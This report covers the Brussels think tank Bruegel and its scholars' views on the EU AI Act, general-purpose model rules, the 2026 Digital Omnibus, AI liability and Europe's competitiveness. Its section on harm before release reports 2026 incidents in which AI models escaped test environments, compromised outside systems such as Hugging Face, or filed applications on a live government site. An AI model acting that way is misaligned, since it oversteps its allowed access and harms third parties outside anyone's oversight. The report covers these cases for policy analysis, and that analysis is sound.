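# Bruegel on the EU AI Act, digital regulation and Europe's AI competitiveness

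## Bruegel and the European AI rules it studies

Bruegel is an economic think tank in Brussels. It opened in 2005 and works on European economic policy, including public finances, banking, trade, energy and digital markets. Its scholars began writing about the European Union's rules for artificial intelligence before the EU adopted them, and they still do. Those rules centre on the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which sets duties for AI systems and models according to their risk.

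The main authors on the subject are J. Scott Marcus, Bertin Martens and Mario Mariniello. They have written about how the law should treat general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. They have also asked whether lighter digital rules would make Europe more competitive, and whether Europe should build frontier models, the most capable of their day, or adopt models built by others. They do not always agree, and none of them speaks for the institute. Bruegel (2025) says in its membership brochure that it "takes no institutional standpoint" and that each publication reflects the views of its authors. A headline such as "Bruegel wants the AI Act changed" therefore usually attributes an author's view to the institute.

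### Money and independence

Governments and companies provide almost equal shares of Bruegel's income. According to the brochure, state members supply 30.9 percent, corporate members 30.3 percent, and institutional members, mostly central banks and public lenders, 8.6 percent, with the rest coming from other revenue. As of May 2025, the state members were 18 EU governments and the United Kingdom. The 48 corporate members included Amazon, Apple, Google, Huawei, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, so several of the firms with the most at stake in EU digital law help fund research on it.

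According to Bruegel's *Transparency* page, every corporate member pays €50,000 a year, and no single member contributes more than 5 percent of the budget. If all 48 companies paid that fee, total income was roughly €7.9 million, and the seven technology firms together provided between 4 and 5 percent of it. Most of the money goes into the general budget rather than to particular studies, but there are exceptions. An exception involves Mastercard, which is also a corporate member. Its Center for Inclusive Growth supported the project that produced Mariniello's opinion piece *Brussels' Digital Plan Leaves the Key Issue Unaddressed* (2020), as a note under the article discloses.

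Members could also influence Bruegel's choice of topics. They elect the board every three years, and the board approves the research programme, which the fellows design in consultation with members. Bruegel nevertheless maintains that its research and publication stay independent. Its main safeguard is a 2006 statement on research integrity, which binds researchers by contract and covers political, national and commercial conflicts of interest. Scholars also publish a yearly declaration of outside interests. Marcus (2024), in *Annual Disclosure of Outside Interests*, listed an unpaid seat on a scientific committee at the European University Institute in Florence and paid lectures there.

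An outside panel reviews the institute every three years. The latest review, *Review Task Force Report 2025* (2025), rated Bruegel's work on European digital regulation, including the AI Act, as particularly high quality. Bruegel's members appoint the panel, so this praise is weaker evidence than an independent reviewer's would be. The panel also found that revenue had grown by about 23 percent between 2022 and 2024, mainly from companies, and asked Bruegel to stay vigilant about this growth. Yet it recommended giving stakeholders, some of them "major players in their sectors", a larger role in the research's hypotheses and validation methods. Of the 164 people who answered the panel's survey, 68 percent considered Bruegel's research neutral towards business, 27 percent pro-business and 5 percent critical of business, but the panel described the sample as unrepresentative.

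Bruegel is not alone in this. *Think tanks in Brussels* (2026), a study from HCSP, a French government planning body, found that American funders, especially technology companies, were clearly dominant in a sample of Brussels think tanks. This is a reason to check the think tanks' arguments about AI against evidence from elsewhere, though it doesn't show that money has distorted any particular argument.

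### Formats

Bruegel's publications differ considerably in how much evidence they contain. In 2024 it produced 33 policy briefs, 21 working papers, 44 Analyses and 54 First Glances. A policy brief is a long, referenced argument that ends in recommendations. Mariniello's *Efficiency and distribution in the European Union's digital deregulation push* (2025), a typical example, builds a small economic model, applies it to the Commission's plans and supports the result with several pages of references. An Analysis is shorter and usually argues from existing evidence, although some contain original counts. A First Glance is a quick comment on a current event that can give the author's view, but most of the evidence for that view is in other work.

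The AI writings appear in all of these. Marcus made his case on generative AI in an Analysis of July 2023. Mariniello set out his plan for repairing AI regulation in a policy brief of June 2026. Several of his pieces on adopting AI and on technological sovereignty (the ability to use key technology without depending on the goodwill of foreign governments or firms) are First Glances. Martens has written about AI investment in policy briefs, and about copyright and the Commission's reforms in Analyses.

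### The three authors

Marcus came to policy from engineering. He has a first degree in political science from the City College of New York and a master's from Columbia University's engineering school, and he was chief technology officer of Genuity, a large internet backbone company. From 2001 to 2005 he advised the US Federal Communications Commission on internet technology, and for the next ten years he was a director at WIK-Consult, a German consultancy on regulated network industries. He was a Senior Fellow at Bruegel when he wrote about the draft AI Act in 2023. He has since left Bruegel, whose *J. Scott Marcus* profile describes the fellowship in the past tense and lists no work after September 2024. The Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), also in Brussels, now lists him as an Associate Senior Research Fellow in its own *J. Scott Marcus* profile. He is also a part-time professor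 at the European University Institute.

Martens is an economist with a doctorate from the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. He spent much of his career in the European Commission, where he was deputy chief economist for trade and later led research on the digital economy at the Joint Research Centre in Seville, the Commission's in-house science service. He joined Bruegel in May 2022, according to IAPP's *Bertin Martens*, and is a Senior Fellow there. Bruegel's *Bertin Martens* profile lists his fields as data markets, online platforms and copyright, and his writing on AI often starts from the question of who may use which data.

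Mariniello specialises in industrial organisation, the economics of markets and competition, and received his doctorate in the field from the European University Institute in 2008. Like Martens, he has criticised the Commission and is a former employee of it. He worked on the chief economist's team in its competition department, was a digital adviser at its internal think tank under Jean-Claude Juncker, and worked on AI in workplaces at its employment department. He wrote the textbook *Digital Economic Policy* (2022) and, according to Bruegel's *Mario Mariniello* profile, added a degree in philosophy in 2025. He was a Non-resident Fellow at the time of his November 2025 brief on deregulation, according to the reprint *The EU's digital deregulation push*, and had become a Senior Fellow by November 2026.

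### What the AI Act requires

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 as a law about uses of AI. It sorts AI systems into tiers. The Act bans practices in the top tier, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour or scraping facial images from the internet to build recognition databases. The next tier covers high-risk systems, where errors can harm people's safety or rights. Some are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices or lifts. Others are used in listed fields, including hiring, credit scoring, education and policing. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of their training data, keep documentation and logs, allow for human oversight, and show that the system complies with the Act. These are ex-ante rules, which a company has to meet before its product reaches the market.

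A lighter tier of rules covers transparency. Providers must make clear to users that a chatbot is a machine, and must mark synthetic images, audio, video and text as artificial. The Act adds almost no new duties for most other systems, such as spam filters.

General-purpose models fitted this scheme badly, because a model that can both draft a poem and screen job applicants has no single use to classify. Parliament and the member states were still working on the draft when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and they added separate rules for the models themselves. They reached political agreement in December 2023.

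A provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give companies that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used in training. Free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they carry systemic risk, which in the Act means the risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and attack, and test it, including by trying to make it misbehave.

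The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) times the number of tokens (the fragments of text it learns from). A model with 100 billion parameters would cross the threshold at about 17 trillion tokens. A provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that its model does not pose systemic risk despite its size. The Commission can also designate smaller models on other grounds, and it can change the threshold. Compute is an attractive criterion because it is easy to measure before anyone has tested a model, but it is only an indirect measure of what the model can do.

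The duties are broad, so a code of practice fills in the detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it in July 2025 with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary and gives companies a way to show that they comply, which they otherwise have to do by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the French developer Mistral signed, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused.

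The AI Office, a department of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate models and require changes, and the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect a year after providers' obligations did.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
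| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement powers over general-purpose models; most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans added in 2026; marking of synthetic content by older systems |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties in the listed fields (originally 2 August 2026) |
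| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

### The amendments of 2026

The two delays at the bottom of the table come from the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's package to simplify EU digital laws. Martens explained in *The European Union needs more than the digital omnibus* (2025) that the Commission issued the package as two draft laws on 19 November 2025. The one on AI became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties would have started.

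The preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the reasons for the delay. The technical standards for compliance were late, as were the national authorities and testing bodies, which made compliance more burdensome than legislators had expected. Legislators insisted that the changes would not lower the level of protection, but that is hard to reconcile with one consequence of the delay. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties start are covered only if their design later changes significantly, with a separate deadline of August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities. A hiring tool that goes on sale in autumn 2027 can therefore stay outside the high-risk rules as long as its design does not change significantly.

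Other changes make compliance easier. Companies somewhat above the size limit for small and medium-sized firms now get simplified paperwork and lower caps on fines. The duty to ensure that staff understand AI has become a duty to support their learning. A narrower definition of "safety component" removes from the high-risk tier any functions that serve only convenience or performance, if their failure would not endanger anyone. Machinery moves largely out of the Act, and the Commission is to write equivalent requirements into the machinery law by August 2028.

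The regulation is stricter than the original in other places. It bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, including systems that lack reasonable safeguards against such foreseeable use. It also makes the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office can inspect premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover for these systems. The regulation does not change the duties for general-purpose models, the 10^25 threshold or the enforcement date of August 2026.

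### The other digital laws

Bruegel authors rarely discuss the AI Act on its own, because the same companies are subject to several other laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) of 2016 governs personal data and limits companies to the data they need for a stated purpose. The Digital Markets Act requires the largest platforms to open some of their services to competitors. The Digital Services Act requires online intermediaries to act against illegal content and disclose how they moderate content. The Data Act gives users of connected products a right to the data those products generate and makes it easier to switch cloud providers.

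Marcus helped compile the standard list of such laws with Kamil Sekut, then an analyst at Bruegel, and Kai Zenner, who runs the office of a centre-right member of the European Parliament. Bruegel published the third edition, *A dataset on EU legislation for the digital world* (2024), which sorts laws, pending proposals and announced plans into twelve fields. CEPS published the fourth. In *Simplifying EU law*, Marcus and Sekut (2024) used this dataset to make what they called a rough count of digital laws: seven in 2000, 20 in 2011 and 88 in 2024.

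The growth is real, but the number is an imprecise measure of burden. The table in the CEPS edition, *A dataset of EU legal and policy instruments for the digital world* (Zenner, Marcus and Sekut, 2025), lists the GDPR and the AI Act, but also toy safety, the common VAT system and spending programmes such as Horizon Europe, which funds research. A company that builds AI products may never encounter many of these, while complying with the GDPR alone can occupy a whole department.

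## How Bruegel's scholars would regulate general-purpose AI

Marcus, Martens and Mariniello think the AI Act's original method suits general-purpose models badly because it bases most duties on what a product is for. They differ on the remedy. Marcus wanted extra duties for the models themselves, with the heaviest for the most important ones. Martens thought the effect of such duties would depend on details the Commission had yet to write. Mariniello would ask less of companies before release and hold them to account more firmly afterwards.

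### Marcus: heavier duties for systemic models

In *Adapting the European Union AI Act to Deal with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus (2023) responded to a draft of the Act that predated ChatGPT. The draft's risk categories, modelled on older EU product law, were a poor fit for foundation models (the usual name for general-purpose models in 2023) because these models have many uses, each with its own risks.

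Marcus listed nine risks of generative AI: disinformation, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, biased training data, encouragement of self-harm, job losses, convincing false answers, high energy use, misuse by criminals or terrorists, and the unpaid use of copyrighted work. Developers can test a model for some of these before release, such as false answers, but they can't test for how many jobs their customers will cut. The list omits loss of human control over AI, a prominent worry by autumn 2026, though Marcus did warn that research on alignment (making models behave as intended) was underfunded.

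The European Parliament had already proposed that every provider of a foundation model identify foreseeable risks, test the model and document it. Marcus gave inaccuracy and discrimination in GPT-4 as examples of foreseeable risks. OpenAI could expect both because it knew that the training data favoured some languages, as over 60 percent of websites are in English. Marcus supported the three duties but found them vague, and too heavy if every provider had to meet them in full. The duties might also strengthen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which were already hard to catch up with.

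He proposed separating systemically important models from the rest, as the Digital Services Act does with very large platforms. Firms that build systemic models tend to be larger and can better afford compliance, while a small firm with few customers usually does less damage when something goes wrong. Smaller developers would still have to identify risks, test and document, because their models can also end up in high-risk products. But their tests would be less demanding, with guidance on how much testing is enough.

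The Act as adopted resembles this plan in structure, but it differs in several details.

| Issue | Marcus, July 2023 | The Act as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers | Systemic models and all others | The same division |
| Criteria for systemic models | Compute, data and investment before release; downloads, revenue and downstream use afterwards | Presumption above 10^25 operations; the Commission can designate others on grounds that include user numbers |
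| Duties for other models | Lighter risk identification, testing and documentation | Documentation, a copyright policy and a training-data summary, but no general duty to assess risks or test |
| Changes over time | The Commission adds and removes models | The Commission can designate models, reassess them and change the threshold |
| Incidents | Mandatory reporting for systemic models, possibly using an OECD framework | Mandatory reporting of serious incidents for systemic models |
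| Outside checks | Help from researchers and civil society; no firm view on compulsory audits | Providers test their own models; the AI Office can also evaluate them |
| Security | Heavy investment in safety and security | A duty to protect systemic models, with no minimum spending |
| Energy | Internationally agreed indicators | Energy use in the technical documentation |
| Copyright | Clearer rules on training and royalties in the Copyright Directive | A policy for complying with existing copyright law |

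The Act differs most from Marcus's proposals in requiring less of smaller developers. According to *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025), from CERRE, another Brussels think tank, providers of models without systemic risk have no monitoring duties after release and don't have to exchange information about serious incidents with the companies that build on their models. If one customer discovers a fault, the others may therefore never hear about it.

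Marcus saw an adjustable list of systemic models as an advantage, because regulation could adapt as the market changed. The Centre for European Reform's *Implementing the AI Act* points out a drawback for companies, which is that a product that seems safe to regulators now may later come under tight supervision. The think tank therefore wanted the Commission to publish guidelines on how it would use its power to change the list.

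### Martens: a law whose effect depends on the details

In *The European Union AI Act*, Martens (2024) starts from the same problem as Marcus. He was writing in March 2024, when legislators had agreed the Act's text but not formally approved it, and he described the Act as essentially a product safety law. Such laws work when a product has one purpose, because a regulator can then assess the risks of that purpose. An engineer can list the ways a lift might fail and test for each, but nobody can list all the ways a model with almost unlimited uses might fail.

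Legislators tried to work around this with a general obligation to avoid harm to fundamental rights. Martens doubted that the obligation would resolve much, because people disagree about what counts as harm. His example was discrimination by price or income, which can help poorer customers or exploit them, so a rule that either allows or bans it will be wrong in some cases.

Martens also questioned the link between size and risk that Marcus relied on. Smaller models can be as versatile as large ones and usually give less accurate answers, so their risks are not necessarily low enough to justify light duties. Martens wrote that no available model had reached the Act's computing threshold, but his own estimate for GPT-4 was 2 × 10^25 operations, twice that threshold. His more useful point was that the threshold might eventually capture all new large models, because it would then no longer single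 out the riskiest.

Rules that examine one model at a time can also miss risks that arise when developers connect models to apps, plugins and online platforms. If a travel website adds an AI application, the "deployer", the party responsible for its use, could be either the website or the application's provider. Martens thought the Act left such cases to later guidance.

This is why he left the Act's overall effect open. The Commission and its new AI Office had limited staff and still had to produce more than a dozen guidelines and detailed legal acts. Good ones might make European approval a mark of quality and lead other countries to adopt similar rules, so that developers would gain little by moving away, while poor ones would leave small firms with high costs and legal uncertainty. Small developers might also stay below the threshold to avoid the heavier duties and so remain far from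 the frontier, the opposite of what Marcus hoped his tiers would achieve.

His question is still only partly answered. Most leading Western developers signed the code of practice for general-purpose models, so they found at least that part of the Act workable enough to accept. But the high-risk rules will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so nobody can yet observe how they affect innovation.

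### Mariniello: less before release, more afterwards

Mariniello bases his case on harms that nobody foresees. In *Deregulating artificial intelligence will not boost EU tech markets* (2026), he noted that most of the Act's requirements depend on an application's intended purpose, which leaves a gap for unexpected uses. He mentioned "nudification" programs, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, and the still unclear effects of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. Adding more checks before release does little about uses that the people writing the checks did not imagine. He added that public authorities might need better tools for monitoring AI.

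According to Bruegel's summary, his policy brief of 11 June 2026, *The right balance*, argues that the EU should lower the ex-ante burden in return for robust monitoring, judicial review and liability after release. The summary of his article of 16 September calls for more supervision and liability to deal with harm after deployment, but does not repeat the offer of lighter duties. On 9 November he proposed that Europe lead a global compact on reporting AI incidents, with a "common floor" for sharing information about failures.

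The summaries describe the trade as a reform of EU AI regulation in general, without specifying which parts would apply to models and which to high-risk systems. Comparing each instrument with the existing rules shows where it would make a difference.

Easing the duties that apply before release would matter most for high-risk systems, which are subject to most of those duties. It would be harder to justify for systemic-risk models, because it would weaken the main checks on the models that can do the most damage.

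Monitoring already covers both high-risk systems and models, though unevenly. Market surveillance authorities check high-risk systems once they are on sale, but the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found only eight of 27 national contact points on the official list in March 2026. The AI Office supervises models. Stronger monitoring would add most for models without systemic risk, given the gap that CERRE describes. By contrast, the Commission proposed in the Digital Omnibus to remove the prescribed common plan for monitoring high-risk systems after sale, which a Council of the EU document lists among the simplifications.

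Judicial review could also apply to both. Companies can already challenge fines in court. People harmed by AI have fewer options under the Act. They can complain to an authority and, for many high-risk systems, demand an explanation of a decision. Consumer groups can bring collective actions, but Tech Policy Press' *Europe Is Looking to Water Down AI Protections. It Should Reinforce Them* warns that these are expensive and hard to fund.

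The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so liability can reach both models and high-risk systems. The directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, according to KI-Codex, a German blog on AI law. Claimants must prove that a defect caused their damage, but not that the manufacturer was at fault. CEPS planned its 2025 task force on AI liability around the gaps that remain, such as algorithmic discrimination, economic loss and violations of personality rights.

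In an invented example, a start-up in 2028 sells a recruitment tool that runs on another company's general-purpose model. After an update to the model, the tool starts ranking applicants lower if they have taken long parental leave. A logistics company using the tool rejects 400 people before anyone notices.

Under the current Act, the start-up has to manage risks, check its data and document the tool before selling it. It may carry out the assessment itself, because hiring tools don't need approval from an outside body. Those checks could easily miss a fault that appears only after an update. The logistics company must monitor the tool and report serious incidents, and the authority can order a correction. A rejected applicant can ask for an explanation and complain. If she wants compensation, her best option is probably to sue the employer under national equality law, since the Act gives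 her no claim for damages against the start-up or the model's provider.

Under Mariniello's proposal, the start-up would do less paperwork before the sale. Closer monitoring should reveal the pattern sooner, and the prospect of compensating 400 people would give the start-up a reason to test every update, even if no rule required it. The best argument for his approach is that liability encourages precautions no regulator has thought of. But it works only if somebody detects the harm, and each applicant sees only her own rejection. The authority would have to compare results across many applications, so liability would achieve little here without good monitoring.

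### The missing liability law

The EU once planned to adopt both parts of this bargain. Chambers and Partners' *The EU's Approach to AI Liability* traces the policy back to 2017, when the European Parliament drew attention to damage caused by robots that learn from experience and behave unpredictably. In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI output that led to the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Tech Policy Press notes that the AI Act offered people limited redress because legislators expected this directive to fill the gap.

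The EU then delayed the high-risk rules in 2026. It has thus eased pre-release duties without adding the liability that Mariniello wants in return. His proposal is vulnerable because a government can take the easier step of reducing those duties and postpone liability indefinitely. CEPA's *Europe Struggles to Address AI Liability* argues that the revised Product Liability Directive and national law remain insufficient, and that most of the risk now falls on small businesses and citizens who adopt AI.

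*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the European Parliament was debating liability again in October 2026, with Socialists and Greens wanting AI companies to be liable in the same way as other manufacturers. Arba Kokalari, the centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the AI omnibus, replied that the AI Act was already a full rulebook, parts of which had yet to take effect. Those parts will add more duties and fines but still no right to damages, although it is reasonable to want to see how a law works before adding another. Not everyone in the industry opposes liability. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had suggested a framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

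### Harm that is hard to trace or repair

Some cases would be hard to resolve even under a new liability law. Fortunato (2026), in *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, argues that liability rules depend on identifying an actor, an action and a harm, and fail when the cause lies in thousands of interactions between AI agents. This is a legal version of Martens's point about combinations of models. A presumption of causation, like the one in the withdrawn directive, would help a claimant who knows which company to sue but cannot prove how its system failed. It would be much less help to a claimant who cannot identify the company.

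It also matters who is liable for harm from false AI output. In the economic model in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026), making the operator liable can be desirable only if it leads the operator to monitor the system, and the best arrangement may change as the technology develops. In the invented hiring case, this favours holding the logistics company liable if it can realistically check the rankings. If it can't, the result gives no reason to hold it liable rather than the start-up or the model's provider. The finding is theoretical, so it cannot settle how real employers would behave.

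The most serious problem with acting only after AI causes harm is that compensation cannot reverse some harms, such as deaths. Liability also gives a developer too little reason to be careful if the possible damage exceeds its assets, because it cannot pay out more than it owns. Requiring insurance could reduce this problem, but only for losses that insurers can and will cover. For the most capable models, liability can therefore supplement checks before release but is a poor replacement for them.

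Bruegel's analysis of 27 October 2026, *Why AI goes rogue and what can be done about it*, supports using both precautions and responses to failures. It concludes that technical, political and behavioural responses to rogue AI exist but cannot eliminate the risks. If some risk remains after every precaution, regulators need a way to respond to failures, which favours Mariniello's position. They also have a reason to keep the precautions, since no later response is certain to work.

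### Harm before release

In several incidents in 2026, AI models harmed outsiders during testing, so rules for "post-deployment harm" would come too late. In July, OpenAI models left their test environment during an internal evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a test.

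The Commission maintains that the Act covers such cases. It told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that providers of advanced models must control each model's systemic risks, including the risk of losing control, "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, was less sure about enforcement. He pointed out that the Act is product legislation and relies on concepts such as placing a product on the market. The AI Office can restrict or recall a model in the EU, but this would have little effect on a model that nobody has released. Gori also noted that under the Product Liability Directive a manufacturer can argue that a product left its control against its will. An AI company might use this defence after an escape, and a court would have to decide whether its precautions had been adequate.

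The Commission's position is stronger on companies' obligations than on the consequences of breaching them. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, wants a liability law that expressly covers testing and development. That would address the weakness more directly than Mariniello's approach of supervision and liability after deployment. Obligations for the largest models would then begin with training and internal use, regardless of when the models are released.

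### Reporting incidents

Marcus proposed mandatory incident reporting in 2023, and Mariniello's November article extends the idea across borders. Reporting has the best chance of preventing irreversible harm of all the measures that apply after an incident, because a report of a minor failure can help other developers avoid a major one. This works only if the reports include near misses and reach those developers.

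In September 2026, the research organisation GovAI examined the Hugging Face case in *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified the EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or oblige developers to share lessons routinely across the industry. California officials decided that the same incident fell below their state's threshold for mandatory reporting. GovAI recommends that reporting rules cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and that serious ones be investigated independently. It also recommends that developers preserve specified data and make it easier to establish which agent did what, which would help with the tracing problem in liability cases. Protection for companies that report early and candidly would begin as a pilot.

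AI companies have not always filed required incident reports. According to Soares, the Commission acknowledged that OpenAI had failed to submit a required report about an incident in May, when its models left a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service for sharing software. The AI Office could not yet enforce the reporting duty at the time. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

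Outside the EU, companies have still more discretion. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how an Anthropic model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live US government website during testing. Anthropic reported the incident itself. A White House task force then said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and assigned an official to design the process. At the end of November, Fischer and Presta (2026) found in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decided how, when and what to report.

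A common floor would therefore add most in countries with weak rules or none, while the EU could keep stricter ones. Other governments are considering similar plans. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed a voluntary pilot for sharing reports of failures and near misses, according to EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026). Finland and Norway lead a separate initiative for an international body to monitor AI safety. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (2026), it has 20 other signatories and the EU's support. But the United States opposes international regulation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are American, so an agreement without the United States would depend heavily on what European law can already make them disclose.

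## Whether lighter digital rules would help Europe's economy

The European Commission thinks the cost of its digital rules is one reason European technology companies trail American ones, and it wants to reduce that cost. Mariniello thinks the Commission conceals what people may lose when it relaxes a rule, while Martens thinks the reforms are too modest to achieve much.

### Efficiency and distribution

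In his Bruegel brief of 20 November 2025, Mariniello distinguishes a rule's efficiency effects, which change the total value an economy produces, from its distributive effects, which change who receives that value. Many rules have both. If a law makes it easier to leave a dominant online platform, competition may make the whole market more productive, and some of the platform's profit also passes to its customers.

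He builds a small model in which the Commission has one tool, regulation, and uses it to produce two public goods. One is productivity, measured as the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital cannot explain. The other is "digital fairness", which includes privacy, online safety, cybersecurity, consumer protection and ethical standards for AI. Total value is their sum:

change in total value = change in productivity + change in digital fairness

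A reform has an efficiency effect if it raises the sum of productivity and fairness, and a distributive effect if it lowers either one. If a reform adds three units of productivity and removes one unit of fairness, the total rises by two, but people who care mostly about fairness are worse off. A technology company's shareholders may welcome such a reform, while a minority group at risk of online discrimination may not.

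The production-possibility frontier is the most an economy can have of one good, such as productivity, for a given amount of another, such as digital privacy. Badly designed rules keep an economy inside the frontier, where better rules can increase both. Mariniello thinks the EU is inside the frontier and could improve its rules, for example by merging duplicate reports. Once an economy is on the frontier, more of one good means less of the other. Surveys suggest that Germans value digital privacy more than Americans do. If Europeans in general share that preference, the best point on the frontier for the EU has lower productivity than the best point for the United States, and redesigning the rules cannot remove that part of the gap.

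The model has no common unit for comparing its two goods, because nobody knows how much productivity would make up for a given loss of privacy. It therefore provides no way to tell whether a reform is worthwhile, but it helps identify which losses the Commission should estimate and justify.

### Three charges against the Commission

Mariniello first argues that the evidence behind the Commission's omnibus proposals is weak. The Commission issued them without impact assessments, which can take more than a year, because it considered the reforms too urgent to wait. It had also set its targets in advance. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, wanted reporting obligations to fall by at least 25 percent for large companies and 35 percent for smaller ones. Mariniello objects that reducing the burden is only a means of creating value, so it makes little sense to fix the size of the cut before studying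 its effects.

Mariniello also accuses the Commission of hiding trade-offs. One proposal would loosen the rules on pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. Another company may still be able to link such data to a person. The accompanying 207-page staff document devotes little more than one page to measuring who would gain or lose from this change. The Commission was no more candid when it was adding rules. Mariniello checked the impact assessments for 14 major digital initiatives since 2019 and found that none mentioned possible harm to growth.

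Mariniello's third criticism is of the narrow aim of catching up with the United States. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who wrote an influential report on EU competitiveness, complained that the GDPR had raised the cost of data by about 20 percent for European companies compared with American ones. Mariniello answers that the GDPR limits companies to the data they need, so it is meant to make data more expensive. This is a good reply to the claim that the whole 20 percent is waste, but it doesn't show that the protection is worth the added cost.

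Mariniello also wants the EU to consider which kinds of technology its rules encourage. He calls an effect "mitigating" if it moves value between companies without changing how they do business, as when the Digital Markets Act stops platforms from favouring their own services. A "steering" effect changes the direction of technology, as when the GDPR led some start-ups towards software that protects privacy. By copying the American path, Europe would give up this influence and be more exposed if investment in AI turns out to be a bubble.

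### A test case: sensitive personal data

The GDPR prohibits companies, with some exceptions, from using data on matters such as health, religion or sexual orientation. The Commission's plans would make it easier to use such data to train AI. Mariniello mentions this only as a short example, but his whole framework can be applied to it.

More data may make models more accurate and so raise productivity, while digital fairness includes privacy and protection against discrimination. Whether productivity and fairness conflict depends on how the data is used. A developer that wants to check whether its hiring tool disadvantages a religious minority needs to know who belongs to that minority, so access to the data can improve both accuracy and fairness. But a developer that uses religion to predict which customers will tolerate a higher price gains at those customers' expense.

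The third step is to identify the people and companies affected, and the fourth is to choose measurements.

| Group | Possible gain | Possible loss | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | More training data, simpler compliance | Customers' trust | Compliance costs; accuracy gained from the extra data |
| People with sensitive traits | Better detection of bias | Discrimination and leaks | Error rates and decisions by group; data breaches |
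| Small European companies | A clear legal way to test for bias | Ground lost to rivals that hold more data | Revenue by company size and home country |
| Makers of privacy-protecting tools | Little | Weaker demand | Investment in these tools compared with other AI |

Some of the gains would be hard to interpret. In a study of online retail that Mariniello cites, removing gender bias from prediction models raised companies' costs by 8 to 10 percent. This roughly indicates how much a retailer gains from using gender, but part of that gain may come from charging some customers more, which would only transfer value from customers to the retailer.

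Restricting what a model discloses would not protect people enough. In *The European Commission's Digital Omnibus could increase risks, not growth* (2025), written days before the proposals were published, Mariniello pointed out that algorithms can infer gender from a person's salary or browsing history. A model can therefore treat men and women differently without revealing anyone's gender. The framework supports a narrow permission to use sensitive data to test for bias, under strict security, much more clearly than a general permission to train on it.

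### Would weaker protection close the gap?

Mariniello again compared Europe with the United States in his First Glance of March 2026, arguing that Europe's weakness in technology is older than its digital rules. In 2003, Europe accounted for 22 percent of global spending on high-tech research and development, and the United States for 55 percent. By 2013, five years before the GDPR took effect, the shares were 18 and 53 percent. Europe had concentrated instead on industries such as car manufacturing.

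He also points to China, where companies face strict content rules, limits on moving data abroad and frequent new decrees. By one estimate, its best models were still only two months behind American ones. Energy and finance may matter more than regulation. European industry paid more than twice as much for electricity as Chinese industry in 2024, and private investment in AI was far lower in Europe than in the United States.

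These facts make it unlikely that regulation is the main cause of the gap, but they don't show how much it contributes. A law from 2018 cannot have caused a weakness that existed in 2003, but it could have made it worse. The comparison with China is also inexact, because having to censor a chatbot's answers is a different burden from having to limit the personal data a company collects.

Mariniello's argument that large American companies would gain most from lighter rules is stronger. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* likewise warns that looser rules could entrench foreign technology companies. Some of the best figures for this argument come from Nagrath's *The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (2026), which criticises the Act for burdening American firms most. Of the 12 developers likely to have trained a model above the Act's computing threshold, seven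 were American and one was European. If American firms bear most of the costs, they would also keep most of the savings from lighter rules. European users could still benefit from earlier access to new products, but that would not help European developers catch up.

### Martens: reforms that do too little

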